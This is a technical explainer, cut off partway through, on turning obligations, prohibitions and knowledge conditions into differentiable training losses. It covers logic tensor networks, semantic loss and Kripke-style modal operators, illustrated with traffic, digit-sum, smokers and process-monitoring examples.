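# Turning obligations, prohibitions and knowledge conditions into differentiable losses: logic tensor networks, semantic loss and modal losses

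## Obligations, knowledge and training by gradient descent

Neurosymbolic learning combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic logic, in which people write rules explicitly. One of its main techniques turns a logical rule into a differentiable loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from satisfying the rule. Because the loss changes smoothly as the outputs change, ordinary training can lower it. Most of this work concerns rules about what is the case. Rules about what ought to be the case, or about what an agent knows, are harder to convert because logicians write them with operators that ordinary logic lacks.

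Suppose a network controls a car. From a camera image, it computes 0.9 for "the light is red" and 0.6 for "move". The rule, or constraint, is "if the light is red, do not move". These outputs fit the rule badly, and to train the network we need a number that measures how badly they fit.

Under ordinary logic, a rule is either satisfied or broken. If both outputs are rounded at 0.5, both statements are true and the network breaks the rule. Lowering "move" from 0.6 to 0.55 doesn't change that result, so training gets no signal that the change was an improvement. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a proposal for making machine behaviour dependable, similarly criticises deontic logics, the logics of obligation, for returning only "permitted", "forbidden" or "obligatory" when gradient-based control needs a degree of compliance.

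### Loss, gradient and logit

A loss is a number that is low when a network's outputs are good. Training lowers it by adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine how the network maps inputs to outputs. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A simple penalty for the car is the product of the two outputs, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It is 0 when either output is 0, and 1 when both are 1. The penalty rises at a rate of 0.9 as "move" rises and 0.6 as "red" rises, so gradient descent lowers both outputs. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted only "move" to fall.

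A network's last layer usually produces an unbounded number z, the logit, which the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps to a value between 0 and 1. An output of 0.9 comes from a logit of about 2.20, and 0.6 from about 0.41. The slope of the logistic function at output y is y(1 − y), which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. Multiplying this slope by the rate at which the penalty changes with the output gives the change in penalty per unit of logit, which is 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216 for "move" and 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054 for "red". One step of size 1 on the logits lowers "move" to about 0.55 and "red" only to 0.895, and the penalty falls from 0.54 to 0.49. The slope shrinks towards zero at both ends of the curve, so an output very close to 0 or 1 may hardly respond to a penalty, even when it clearly breaks the rule.

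Training usually combines the penalty with an ordinary task loss. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, write the total as

L_total = L_task + β · L_contra,

where L_task is any supervised loss, L_contra is their penalty for logical contradictions, and the weight β trades accuracy on the task against coherence with the rules. Other penalties fit the same form. If the correct label for the image is "red, do not move", the commonest task loss, cross-entropy, charges minus the logarithm of the score for each correct answer: about 0.11 for the light and 0.92 for the movement. With β = 1 the product penalty adds 0.54. The penalty needs no label, so images that nobody has labelled can contribute to it too.

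β is a price. A network can finish training with some violation left, if removing it would cost more in task loss than it saves in penalty. What training buys is therefore soft satisfaction: the constraint holds to a degree, or with some probability.

### Obligation, permission, knowledge and belief

Deontic logic needs only one new operator, O, where Op means "p is obligatory". Then p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, Fp = O¬p, and permissible when its negation is not obligatory, Pp = ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to Ockham and Leibniz. At a red light the car has an obligation not to move, so moving is forbidden. At a green light it has no such obligation, so moving is permissible. If it also has no obligation to move, moving is optional.

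An obligation can go unmet, so Op (p is obligatory) does not imply p, and p does not imply that p is permissible. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who ought to pay a parking fine but doesn't.

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has an operator of the same grammatical kind, Kp, which means "the agent knows that p", where the agent may be a person or a machine. Here Kp implies p, since nobody can know a falsehood, whereas Bp, "the agent believes that p", does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book is the founding text of the subject, took this to be the defining difference between knowledge and belief.

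### Worlds and accessibility

A Kripke model defines the meaning of all these operators. It consists of a set of worlds, which are situations in which every statement is true or false; an accessibility relation, which determines which worlds are accessible from a given world; and a valuation, which records which statements are true in each world. The necessity operator □ means "true in every accessible world", and the possibility operator ◇ means "true in some accessible world". Each can be defined from the other, since ◇p = ¬□¬p. Permission (◇) and obligation (□) are related in the same way.

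Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, works through a traffic example with three worlds. A car is waiting at a red light, and the worlds are the situations it can be in at the next step. Sulc makes permission a matter of degree. With a plain yes or no, the model looks like this:

| Next situation | red | move | red → ¬move | Permissible from a |
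|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: still waiting at red | true | false | true | yes |
| b: driving off after the light has turned green | false | true | true | yes |
| c: driving through on red | true | true | false | no |

The rule of the road is □(red → ¬move). It holds at a because red → ¬move is true in both accessible worlds, a and b. In b, the implication is vacuously true because the light is not red. ◇move also holds at a because the car moves in b, which is a permissible next situation. If c were also accessible, the rule would fail. Sulc observes that a single truth value for "move" could not express that moving is wrong in c and fine in b.

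The meaning of □ depends on what the accessibility relation represents. □ means obligation if the accessible worlds are the acceptable next situations, knowledge if they are the situations an agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, and belief if they are the situations consistent with what the agent believes.

### Four axioms

These readings obey different laws, and each law corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation.

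| Axiom | In words | Condition on accessibility | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) | Obligation (KD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | what an agent knows is true | every world is accessible from itself | yes | no | no |
| 4 | an agent that knows something knows that it knows it | a world two steps away is also one step away | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | an agent that does not know something knows that it does not | worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other | yes | yes | no |
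| D | whatever is obligatory is permissible; beliefs are consistent | every world has at least one accessible world | yes | yes | yes |

The K in the names stands for the principle that if an agent knows p and knows that p implies q, it also knows q. Every Kripke model obeys this principle, which makes the agent of epistemic logic unrealistic in that it knows every consequence of what it knows.

S5 and KD45 are conventions, and philosophers dispute parts of them. Hintikka rejected axiom 5 for knowledge. Timothy Williamson rejected axiom 4 because observation is slightly inexact, an objection that applies directly to anything that perceives through sensors. Suppose a camera measures distance to within one metre. The system then knows that a pedestrian is more than 10 metres away only if the true distance exceeds 11, because at 10.8 metres it cannot rule out 9.9. To know that it knows this,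 it needs a true distance above 12, so at 11.5 metres it knows without knowing that it knows. S5 remains the usual choice in computer science, where the idealisation makes models simpler.

Axiom D, or seriality, requires every world to have at least one accessible world. Without it, a world may have none, and every statement is then vacuously "true in every accessible world". An agent that considers no situation possible would know everything, including contradictions, and a car with no acceptable next situation would be obliged both to move and to stay put. For knowledge, axiom T already implies D, because T makes every world accessible from itself. Obligation lacks T, so D must be a separate axiom. D also rules out conflicts of duty by assumption, which is one reason many deontic logicians are unhappy with KD, known as Standard Deontic Logic.

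### Saying the way is clear

The second example is a system that reports on the road ahead under the rule "say the way is clear only if you know it is", or say → K clear in symbols.

Three situations are enough to show what the rule requires. In the first, the road is empty and the camera has an open view. In the second, the road is empty but a parked van blocks part of the view. In the third, the same van hides a pedestrian. The camera can distinguish the first situation from the other two, but it can't distinguish the second from the third. The system therefore knows that the way is clear only in the first. Reporting "clear" in the second would be true but would still break the rule, because the system can't rule out that a pedestrian is behind the van.

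Letting the system speak whenever its score for "clear" exceeds 0.99, say, does not ensure knowledge in the Kripke sense, which excludes every possibility of error among the worlds in the model. If the two blocked situations produce the same image, a network that computes its output from the image alone gives the same score in both, even though a pedestrian is on the road in one of them. Calibration, meaning that scores match frequencies, does not solve this problem, because the road is not clear in one in a hundred images with a well-calibrated score of 0.99.

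Sulc gives a sharper example, in which a robot is completely confident. Four robots watch a warehouse where four boxes can be placed on eight shelves in 70 ways, and one robot's camera is stuck at "occupied" for shelf 7. In the 35 placements where that shelf is empty, the robot still reports that it knows the shelf is occupied. For this report to be true as a □ statement, the robot's accessibility relation must exclude the actual placement. That violates T, so the robot has a false belief, not knowledge.

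How strict the condition for knowledge is depends on which possible worlds the designer includes in the model, and logic does not settle which ones to include. If one of them is a world where the camera is facing a flawless painted backdrop, a system that relies on the camera can never count as knowing that a road is clear. If the designer leaves out worlds with pedestrians behind vans, the system will count as knowing it on far too little evidence.

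Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, develop a logic for rules of this kind, using belief in place of knowledge ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). A prohibition can depend on what the agent believes, as in "saying 'clear' is forbidden if you do not believe the way is clear". The agent picks the action with the smallest weighted sum of violations, and Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish judging violations by the agent's own beliefs from judging them by the facts. The results can differ for a system with a stuck camera under the simpler norm "do not say 'clear' when someone is on the road". Such a system can commit no violations by its own beliefs while directing cars into pedestrians. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two standards agree under certain conditions, including that the relevant beliefs are true.

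### From "ought to hold" to "holds"

Most differentiable losses have no operators for obligation, prohibition or knowledge. Sulc and Naddour note that researchers who add logical constraints to neural networks have mostly used classical logic, and they describe semantic loss, one of the best-known methods, as "single-world". In practice, the designer takes a duty such as "p is obligatory", deletes the operator, and trains the network to make p true.

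For a simple duty this is reasonable, because the designer has already decided that the network should comply, and the penalty replaces the obligation operator by pushing the network to do so. The logician Alan Ross Anderson also connected obligation with sanction. He defined "p is obligatory" as □(¬p → s), where s originally stood for something like "there is a liability to sanction". On this definition, failing to bring about p necessarily incurs the sanction. A penalty term penalizes failure in much the same way, but Anderson kept the □, so his definition also refers to situations other than the present one.

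The training set does not restore that reference. A loss summed over thousands of images resembles □ in that it reaches zero only if the rule holds on every image. But the images show what happened, while the accessible worlds of a deontic model represent what is permitted to happen. Sulc makes the corresponding point about sequences of events, that an observed transition need not be permissible.

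Deleting the operator changes the meaning of rules that need more than a bare "ought". Permission is ¬O¬p, and without the O it becomes ¬¬p, which is p, so "the car may move on green" turns into "the car moves on green". "The system does not know whether the way is clear" is ¬K clear ∧ ¬K¬clear, and without the K it becomes ¬clear ∧ clear, a contradiction. The rule for the second example becomes "say 'clear' only if the way is clear", which a lucky guess behind the parked van satisfies.

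Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. In 1939 Karl Menger showed that Mally had unintentionally made "A ought to be the case" provably equivalent to "A is the case". The sign for "ought" was therefore superfluous, since it could be inserted or removed anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* reports that almost all later deontic logicians have accepted Menger's verdict that this was a serious defect.

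Conditional duties also lose a distinction. Gupta and colleagues translate deontic logic into answer set programming, a language for rule-based reasoning, and represent obligations as constraints that every solution must meet. Their translation turns "it is obligatory that q implies p" and "if q, then p is obligatory" into the same constraint. They point out that q is evaluated in the accessible world in the first formula and in the current world in the second. In the traffic model, □(red → ¬move) is true at a, but red → □¬move is false there, because the light is red now and driving off after it turns green is acceptable. The second rule would require the car to stay stopped even after the light turned green. A loss built on plain red → ¬move cannot distinguish the two rules.

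Researchers turn rules into training signals in four main ways. Logic tensor networks give every statement a truth degree between 0 and 1, compute a rule's degree from the degrees of its parts, and train the network to raise it. Semantic loss treats the network's outputs as probabilities and penalises the network more the less likely the rule is to hold. Modal losses use differentiable versions of the modal operators □ and ◇ and evaluate the rule over a set of worlds. Other designs build the rule into the network instead of using a penalty, so the outputs cannot break the rule.

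## Logic tensor networks: rules as degrees of truth

A logic tensor network (LTN) uses one first-order language for data, labels and rules, which people who train neural networks usually keep apart. A first-order language is a logic with "for all" and "there is". "Image 17 shows a red light" and "in every image, if the light is red, the car does not move" are both formulas in this language. Training raises the truth degrees of all the formulas together. The best argument for the approach is that anyone who can write a rule in logic gets a penalty for it without having to design one, even if the rule relates several objects or mixes "for all" with "there is".

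Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, proposed the language and named it Real Logic. Each of their rules has an interval of acceptable truth degrees, and the loss is the distance from the rule's degree to that interval. If the interval for the red-light rule is 0.95 to 1, a degree of 0.46 gives a loss of 0.49 and a degree of 0.97 gives a loss of 0. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, dropped the intervals and pushed every formula's truth degree towards 1. Their paper, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2022, also introduced operators better suited to gradient descent, and recent studies build on this version.

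### Grounding

In ordinary logic, symbols refer to objects in an abstract domain. In Real Logic they refer to numbers, and the assignment of numbers to symbols is the grounding. For the car it works like this:

1. A constant names one object, and its grounding is a tensor, an array of numbers. For "image 17" this is the array of pixel values. If nobody knows an object's features, training can learn the array.
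2. A variable stands for a finite sequence of objects, such as the images in the current training batch. "For all x" therefore means "for all images in this batch".
3. A function turns tensors into tensors. For example, distance(x) might estimate from an image how many metres of free road lie ahead.
4. A predicate turns tensors into a truth degree. The car's network supplies red(x) and move(x).

If x ranges over three images, red(x) is a list of three degrees of truth. If y ranges over two images, a formula containing both x and y has six degrees, one for each combination. When only matching pairs make sense, as with images and their labels, a "diagonal" quantifier pairs the first image with the first label, the second with the second, and so on.

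### The red-light rule at 0.46

Badreddine and colleagues compute the connectives with the product operators:

| Connective | Truth degree | Example with red = 0.9 and move = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | ¬move = 0.4 |
| a and b | ab | red ∧ move = 0.54 |
| a or b | a + b − ab | red ∨ move = 0.96 |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab | red → ¬move = 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 |

The rule's degree of truth is 0.46, which is one minus the simple product penalty of 0.54 for the same outputs. Raising the degree therefore lowers "red" as well as "move", just as minimizing that penalty does.

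The product is one of several t-norms, the functions that fuzzy logic uses for "and". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) lists the product as the default for LTNs. The minimum is also a t-norm, but it passes a gradient to only one of its inputs. The Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, a + b − 1), is flat wherever a + b is below 1, so two statements with degrees of truth 0.4 and 0.5 get no gradient.

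Truth degrees don't follow the rules of probability. If "the car moves" has degree 0.6 and "or" is computed as a + b − ab, then "the car moves or it does not move" has degree 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76, though its probability is 1.

### "For all" and tolerance of exceptions

One could treat "for all" as a long "and", but a product over many images collapses. A rule with degree 0.99 on each of 1,000 images would end up at about 0.00004. Badreddine and colleagues use generalised means instead. For degrees a₁ to aₙ and an exponent p of at least 1, the formulas are:

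for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

there is: ((1/n) Σ aᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Suppose the red-light rule has degrees 0.46, 0.95 and 0.99 on three images. The table gives the degree of "for all" and how fast it rises with the rule's degree on each image.

| p | "For all" | Slope, image at 0.46 | Slope, image at 0.95 | Slope, image at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
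| 8 | 0.53 | 0.87 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At p = 1 the formula is a plain average, so good behaviour on two images makes up for bad behaviour on the third. As p grows, the result approaches the minimum, 0.46, and nearly all the gradient goes to the worst image. For a norm, p therefore sets how far exceptions are tolerated, and a higher p tolerates fewer. A low p is acceptable for "Keep to the right", since drivers sometimes have to pass a parked lorry, but "Do not drive through on red" needs a high p.

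Even a high p does not make a prohibition absolute. If the car obeys perfectly on 999 images and flagrantly runs a red light on one, "for all" has degree 0.999 at p = 1, 0.97 at p = 2 and 0.58 at p = 8. A single violation also lowers the degree less as the batch grows. High exponents make training concentrate on outliers, and Badreddine and colleagues warn that such training tends to get stuck and generalise badly. They mostly train at p = 2, and use p = 5 when they query a trained network about a rule.

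"There is" does the opposite, approaching the maximum as p grows. At p = 1 both quantifiers compute the same average, so "for all" and "there is" both have degree 0.80 here. If a designer expressed obligation with "for all" and permission with "there is", the two would always have the same degree at p = 1.

### Gradient failures and their repair

The product operators have zero gradient at a few points. The slope of ab is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so if both degrees are 0, training cannot raise "a and b". "Or" loses its gradient when both parts are 1, and the implication loses it when the condition is 0 and the consequence is 1. Those two failures are milder because the formula is already completely true there.

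When p is above 1, the slope of the quantifier "for all" contains a factor that grows without limit as all the degrees approach 1, so a network that almost satisfies the rule can receive a huge or undefined update. In exact arithmetic, another factor shrinks fast enough to compensate, but a computer can end up multiplying infinity by zero, which is undefined. The quantifier "there is" has the same problem when all the degrees approach 0.

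Badreddine and colleagues repair these operators by moving the inputs slightly away from the trouble. For a very small number ε, they define

π₀(a) = (1 − ε)a + ε, which is never 0, and π₁(a) = (1 − ε)a, which is never 1.

"And" and "there is" use π₀, while "or" and "for all" use π₁. Implication uses π₀ on its condition and π₁ on its consequence. The repaired "and" is no longer a t-norm, because "a and true" no longer equals a exactly. Badreddine and colleagues found the repair important for stable training. It helps more with undefined updates than with missing ones. When both parts of an "and" are 0, the repaired slope is only about ε, so learning from that point is still very slow.

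### Guarded quantifiers

A guarded quantifier covers only the objects that meet a condition. In ordinary logic, "in all red-light images, the car does not move" is equivalent to "in all images, if the light is red, the car does not move". In Real Logic the two can have different degrees of truth. Badreddine and colleagues show this with three objects, which could be three images from the car. Let "red" have degrees 0, 1 and 1, and "does not move" degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The implication has degrees 1, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.833. The guarded version leaves out the first image and averages 0.75.

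The two degrees differ because the implication is vacuously satisfied by the first image, where the light is green, and counts it as perfect obedience. The gap could be much larger in real data. If 97 of 100 images show a green light and the car drives through all three red ones, the implication has degree 0.97 at p = 1 and the guarded rule has degree 0.

A guard needs a definite yes or no for each object, and no gradient passes through it. In the car example, this helps if someone has labelled the lights, because training can then raise the rule's degree of truth only by changing the score for "move". If the guard is a threshold on the network's own score for "red", the rule doesn't apply to any red light that the network misclassifies as green. If a batch contains no red lights, Badreddine and colleagues set "for all" to 1 and "there is" to 0, much as everything is obligatory in a world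 from which no world is accessible.

### From satisfaction to loss

An LTN combines the degrees of all its formulas into one satisfaction level, SatAgg, and the loss is

L = 1 − SatAgg.

SatAgg usually uses the "for all" formula with p = 2. For an image with the correct label "red, do not move", if red(x) has degree 0.9, ¬move(x) has degree 0.4 and the rule has degree 0.46, then SatAgg is 0.53 and the loss is 0.47. SatAgg treats the labels and the rule alike, without the weight β that other methods put on the penalty. The loss also continues to train the classifier after its classifications are correct. A classifier that scores every positive example at 0.7 may make no mistakes, but "all positive examples are positive" still has only degree 0.7.

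Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning*, grant that the "one minus" may be justified in logic, but doubt that it is a principled choice for learning. The use of means for "for all", they object, has no direct justification in logic. They derive the loss from a single function, the additive generator g of a t-norm, which strictly decreases and has g(1) = 0. The generator turns "and" into addition:

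T(a, b) = g⁻¹(g(a) + g(b)),

with a cap on the sum if g(0) is finite. Choosing g(a) = −log a gives the product, and g(a) = 1 − a gives the Łukasiewicz t-norm. Marra and colleagues then treat "for all" as a long "and" and use g itself as the penalty. The outer g cancels g⁻¹, and up to the same cap the loss for "for all x, φ(x)" is the sum of g(φ(x)) over the data. Once the designer has picked g, there is no loss left to choose.

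For degrees 0.46, 0.95 and 0.99, the product generator gives 0.78 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.84, and the Łukasiewicz generator gives 0.54 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.60. If the formulas are just labels, the product case is cross-entropy, so ordinary supervised training is a special case of enforcing the rule "every example has its label". Taking logarithms also avoids the problem of long products shrinking toward zero, because it turns them into sums.

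The generator also determines the implication. For the product, the implication is b/a when b is smaller than a and 1 otherwise, which differs from 1 − a + ab. The red-light rule then has degree 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a loss of 0.81, so even within product logic the loss depends on which implication the designer uses.

Marra and colleagues tested several generators on CiteSeer, a collection of 3,312 scientific papers in six classes, using only the labels as constraints. Training was faster with generators that grow without limit near 0, such as −log a, than with bounded ones, such as 1 − a, because the unbounded ones are much steeper there. At a degree of 0.01, −log a has a slope of size 100, while 1 − a has a slope of size 1 everywhere. A logarithmic penalty is therefore steepest for flagrant violations, as one would want for a prohibition. The advantage was somewhat smaller with Adam, an optimiser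 that adapts its step sizes.

### Duties and knowledge in Real Logic

A prohibition, a conditional obligation and a knowledge condition look like this:

- "Never drive on the pavement": ∀x ¬pavement(x)
- "If the light is red, stop": ∀x (red(x) → stop(x)), or the same rule with red(x) as a guard
- "Say 'clear' only if you know the way is clear": ∀x (say(x) → ?)

The first formula means that the car is never on the pavement. It has the same form as ∀x ¬flies(x), which is a fact about cars, not a duty. The language doesn't mark one as a norm and the other as a description, and training treats them alike. The second formula has the same limitation.

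The third cannot be completed with the connectives of Real Logic, because each connective computes a degree from the degrees of its parts. On an empty road, "clear" has degree 1 with or without the parked van, but the system knows this only when the van is absent. No function of that degree can return 1 without the van and 0 with it. "Ought" fails for the same reason, since "move" is true in both the permissible and the forbidden situation in Sulc's traffic example.

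A designer could add a predicate knowsClear(x) with its own network, but someone would then have to label what the system knows. The principle that knowledge is true would become another formula, ∀x (knowsClear(x) → clear(x)), which training might satisfy only to a degree. Predicates also apply to objects, not formulas, so "knows that it knows" would need another predicate.

The other way is to quantify over situations. "In every situation v that the system cannot tell apart from x, the way is clear" is a first-order formula, and it is the Kripke definition of knowledge written out in full. The designer has to supply the situations and the relation between them. Even then, the soft "for all" makes knowledge a matter of degree. Suppose the system cannot tell apart two situations, one where the way behind the van is clear and one where a pedestrian is there. "Knows that the way is clear" is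 then false under strict □, but the soft "for all" gives it degree 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.29 at p = 2.

Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, have since made relations of this kind part of the language. Formulas in their extension can quantify over time steps, sequence positions or the nodes of a graph, and a relation such as next(t, t₁) is a grid of zeros and ones, or of values in between. For videos in which a digit gradually appears, one of their rules is "if the digit is complete in one frame, it is complete in the next". A guarded "for all" over such a grid has the same form as □. Rinaldi and Serafini do not use it for permitted or indistinguishable situations, and their examples illustrate a software library but do not yet test it systematically.

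### Digits and smokers

Badreddine and colleagues tested whether a rule can make up for missing labels. The network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The rule is that, for each pair of images with sum n, the first shows some digit d₁ and the second some digit d₂, where d₁ + d₂ = n. A guard removes impossible combinations, so for a sum of 3 only 0+3, 1+2, 2+1 and 3+0 receive a gradient. A harder version adds two-digit numbers. The baseline is an ordinary network that predicts the sum directly from the images, and DeepProbLog is a system that computes probabilities with a logic program. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

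| Task and number of training examples | Baseline | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

About one LTN run in five got stuck near its starting point, so Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for both LTN and the baseline. The DeepProbLog figures come from an earlier paper, and I would read nothing into a lead of about one point. But with 1,500 examples, the gap between LTN and the baseline is far too large to result from the selection of runs.

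The results depended heavily on p, the exponent for "there is". Starting at p = 2 gave poor results because the digits that happened to score highest at first got the largest gradients. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 was the most promising choice.

Norms, unlike addition, can have exceptions and be disobeyed. The second experiment, a standard example about smokers and their friends, is closer to this case because its rules conflict with the facts. It has 14 people in two groups. The network is given everyone's smoking status, but cancer status only for the first group, and it learns a vector of five numbers for each person. The rules include "smoking causes cancer", "friends of smokers smoke", "friendship is mutual" and "nobody is their own friend". Two people in the first group smoke and do not have cancer, so no network can satisfy all the rules and facts. Badreddine and colleagues set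 p = 6 for the last two rules listed, where they wanted no exceptions, and p = 2 for the others.

After 1,000 passes over the data, the network had learned the friendships and applied "smoking causes cancer" to the second group. For the two smokers without cancer, it shifted the recorded facts slightly towards the rule. It only partly satisfied "friends of smokers smoke", because satisfying that rule better would have lowered total satisfaction. This is reasonable for uncertain generalisations about health. If the rule were a duty, however, the network could resolve a conflict by altering the facts or by giving up part of the duty, whichever lowered total satisfaction less.

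An early independent test of LTNs had mixed results. In *Real Logic and Logic Tensor Networks*, Jónsson (2018) trained them to recognise objects and their parts in photographs, with rules that exclude predictions such as "the cat is part of the tail". The rules improved classification and made the predictions more consistent. But some choices of operators never worked, and adding constraints made performance vary more between runs, although Jónsson had expected it to vary less.

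### Rules that somebody has to follow

Few LTN studies involve legal or safety rules. Among the applications that Rinaldi and Serafini list, the closest is a 2026 system by Cedric Haufe and Frieder Stolzenburg that checks offers in regulated procurement. Fairness is mostly discussed as a possible application, as when Badreddine and colleagues point to a 2021 proposal for using logic to make networks fairer. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues used a different framework for rules about movement over time and proved their differentiable loss correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The proof rules out mistakes in translating the logic into code, but it does not guarantee that a network trained with the loss will obey the rule.

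The busiest area is process monitoring, where a network uses the steps so far to predict how a case in a hospital, bank or public office will end. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) builds on an LTN classifier, as does *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* by De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), which has the most informative results. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli used four real event logs: one of sepsis patients, two of loan applications and one of traffic fines. Their rules cover the order of steps, timing and attributes of the case. A typical rule is that complications follow if an elderly patient waits more than two hours after surgery for antibiotics.

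De Santis and colleagues found that a plain LTN tends to satisfy the rules at the expense of the predictions, and they train in two stages to prevent this. For the first 5 passes over the data, the labels get a weight of 0.8 and the rules a weight of 0.2. Each rule then gets a score,

g = s̄ · e^(−λ·Var(s)),

where s̄ is the rule's average truth degree on a validation set, Var(s) is the variance of that degree, and λ is 1 or 2. Rules below a threshold drop out, and training continues for 50 passes with the rest. The table shows F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, for networks of the LSTM type, averaged over five runs.

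| Event log | LSTM without logic | LTN, labels only | LTN, labels and all rules | LTN, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.59 | 69.10 | 18.79 | 75.82 |
| Loans 2012 | 52.44 | 53.18 | 45.00 | 57.25 |
| Loans 2017 | 69.47 | 69.71 | 66.27 | 70.67 |
| Traffic fines | 66.93 | 67.31 | 46.35 | 68.20 |

Adding all the rules at full strength made the predictions worse on every log. On the sepsis log, accuracy fell to 21%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to vacuous satisfaction. A network can satisfy a rule such as "if the wait is long, complications follow" for every patient by predicting complications for everyone. The two-stage version beat both the plain LSTM and the LTN without rules on all four logs, but by only about one point on the two larger ones. The version with all the rules lacks both the weighting and the pruning, so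 the comparison cannot show which of the two made the difference.

In a further test, 32.3% of the sepsis cases in the test set complied with the rules, compared with only 4% in training. The two-stage LTN reached an F1 of 89.96, the LSTM 73.26 and the LTN with unpruned rules 37.52. Part of the two-stage LTN's lead comes from the design of the test, because the rules and the correct labels agree in the added cases. F1 also measures how well a network predicts outcomes, not how often it breaks a rule.

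De Santis and colleagues motivate their work with mandatory requirements, such as a ban on transfers to a new beneficiary before an identity check. For such rules, pruning discards the wrong ones first. Suppose that after the first stage the network fully obeys a rule in 60% of cases and fully breaks it in the other 40%. With λ = 1, the rule's score is 0.6 × e^(−0.24) = 0.47. An if-then rule whose condition almost never occurs scores close to 1. Pruning would therefore discard the duty that the network most needs to learn before a rule that hardly ever applies.

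## Semantic loss: the probability that a rule holds

Semantic loss treats a network's outputs as probabilities, not as degrees of truth. The statement "the car moves or it does not move" has probability 1 and therefore a semantic loss of 0, whereas in a logic tensor network it can have a truth degree of 0.76.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed semantic loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* so that training would depend on what a constraint means rather than how it is written. They object that fuzzy operators can give two equivalent formulas different losses.

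### Adding up the satisfying assignments

An assignment is one complete choice of true or false for all the variables in a constraint. The red-light rule has two variables and so four assignments. If the outputs are independent, the probability of an assignment is the product of the probabilities of its parts. With 0.9 for "red" and 0.6 for "move", this gives:

| red | move | Probability | Satisfies red → ¬move |
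|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | no |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | yes |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.46, and the loss is −log 0.46 = 0.78. For a constraint α and outputs p₁ to pₙ, the general formula is

L(α, p) = −log Σ (Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all assignments that satisfy α, the first product covers the variables that are true in the assignment, and the second covers those that are false. Logicians call a satisfying assignment a model, so their name for this sum is a weighted model count.

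A logic tensor network with product operators also gives the red-light rule a value of 0.46. The two calculations agree whenever each variable occurs only once in the formula. Semantic loss takes the negative logarithm of this value, so its gradient at 0.46 is about 2.2 times that of the simple product penalty, and the factor grows as the rule becomes less probable.

Now suppose the car must choose exactly one of three actions, and the outputs are 0.7 for "stop", 0.2 for "slow down" and 0.1 for "drive on". Three assignments satisfy this constraint:

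- only "stop": 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only "slow down": 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only "drive on": 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

They add up to 0.582, so the loss is 0.54. The total rises with "stop" at a rate of 0.46 and falls with the other two outputs at rates of 0.39 and 0.38. Gradient descent therefore raises the output for "stop", which is already the highest, and lowers the other two, without needing a label. If all three outputs were one third, all three rates would be zero and training would not favour any action.

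### What the axioms settle

Xu and colleagues derive the formula from axioms. Three of them carry most of the intuition:

- **Monotonicity.** If one constraint implies another, its loss is at least as high. "Never move" implies the red-light rule, and its loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92, compared with 0.78. It follows that equivalent constraints always have the same loss.
- **Identity.** If the outputs are all exactly 0 or 1 and the constraint demands exactly those values, the loss is zero. Together with monotonicity, this means that any such output vector has zero loss if it satisfies the constraint.
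- **Label-literal correspondence.** For a constraint that fixes a single variable, the loss is proportional to cross-entropy. "Do not move" as a constraint costs the same 0.92 as "does not move" as a label.

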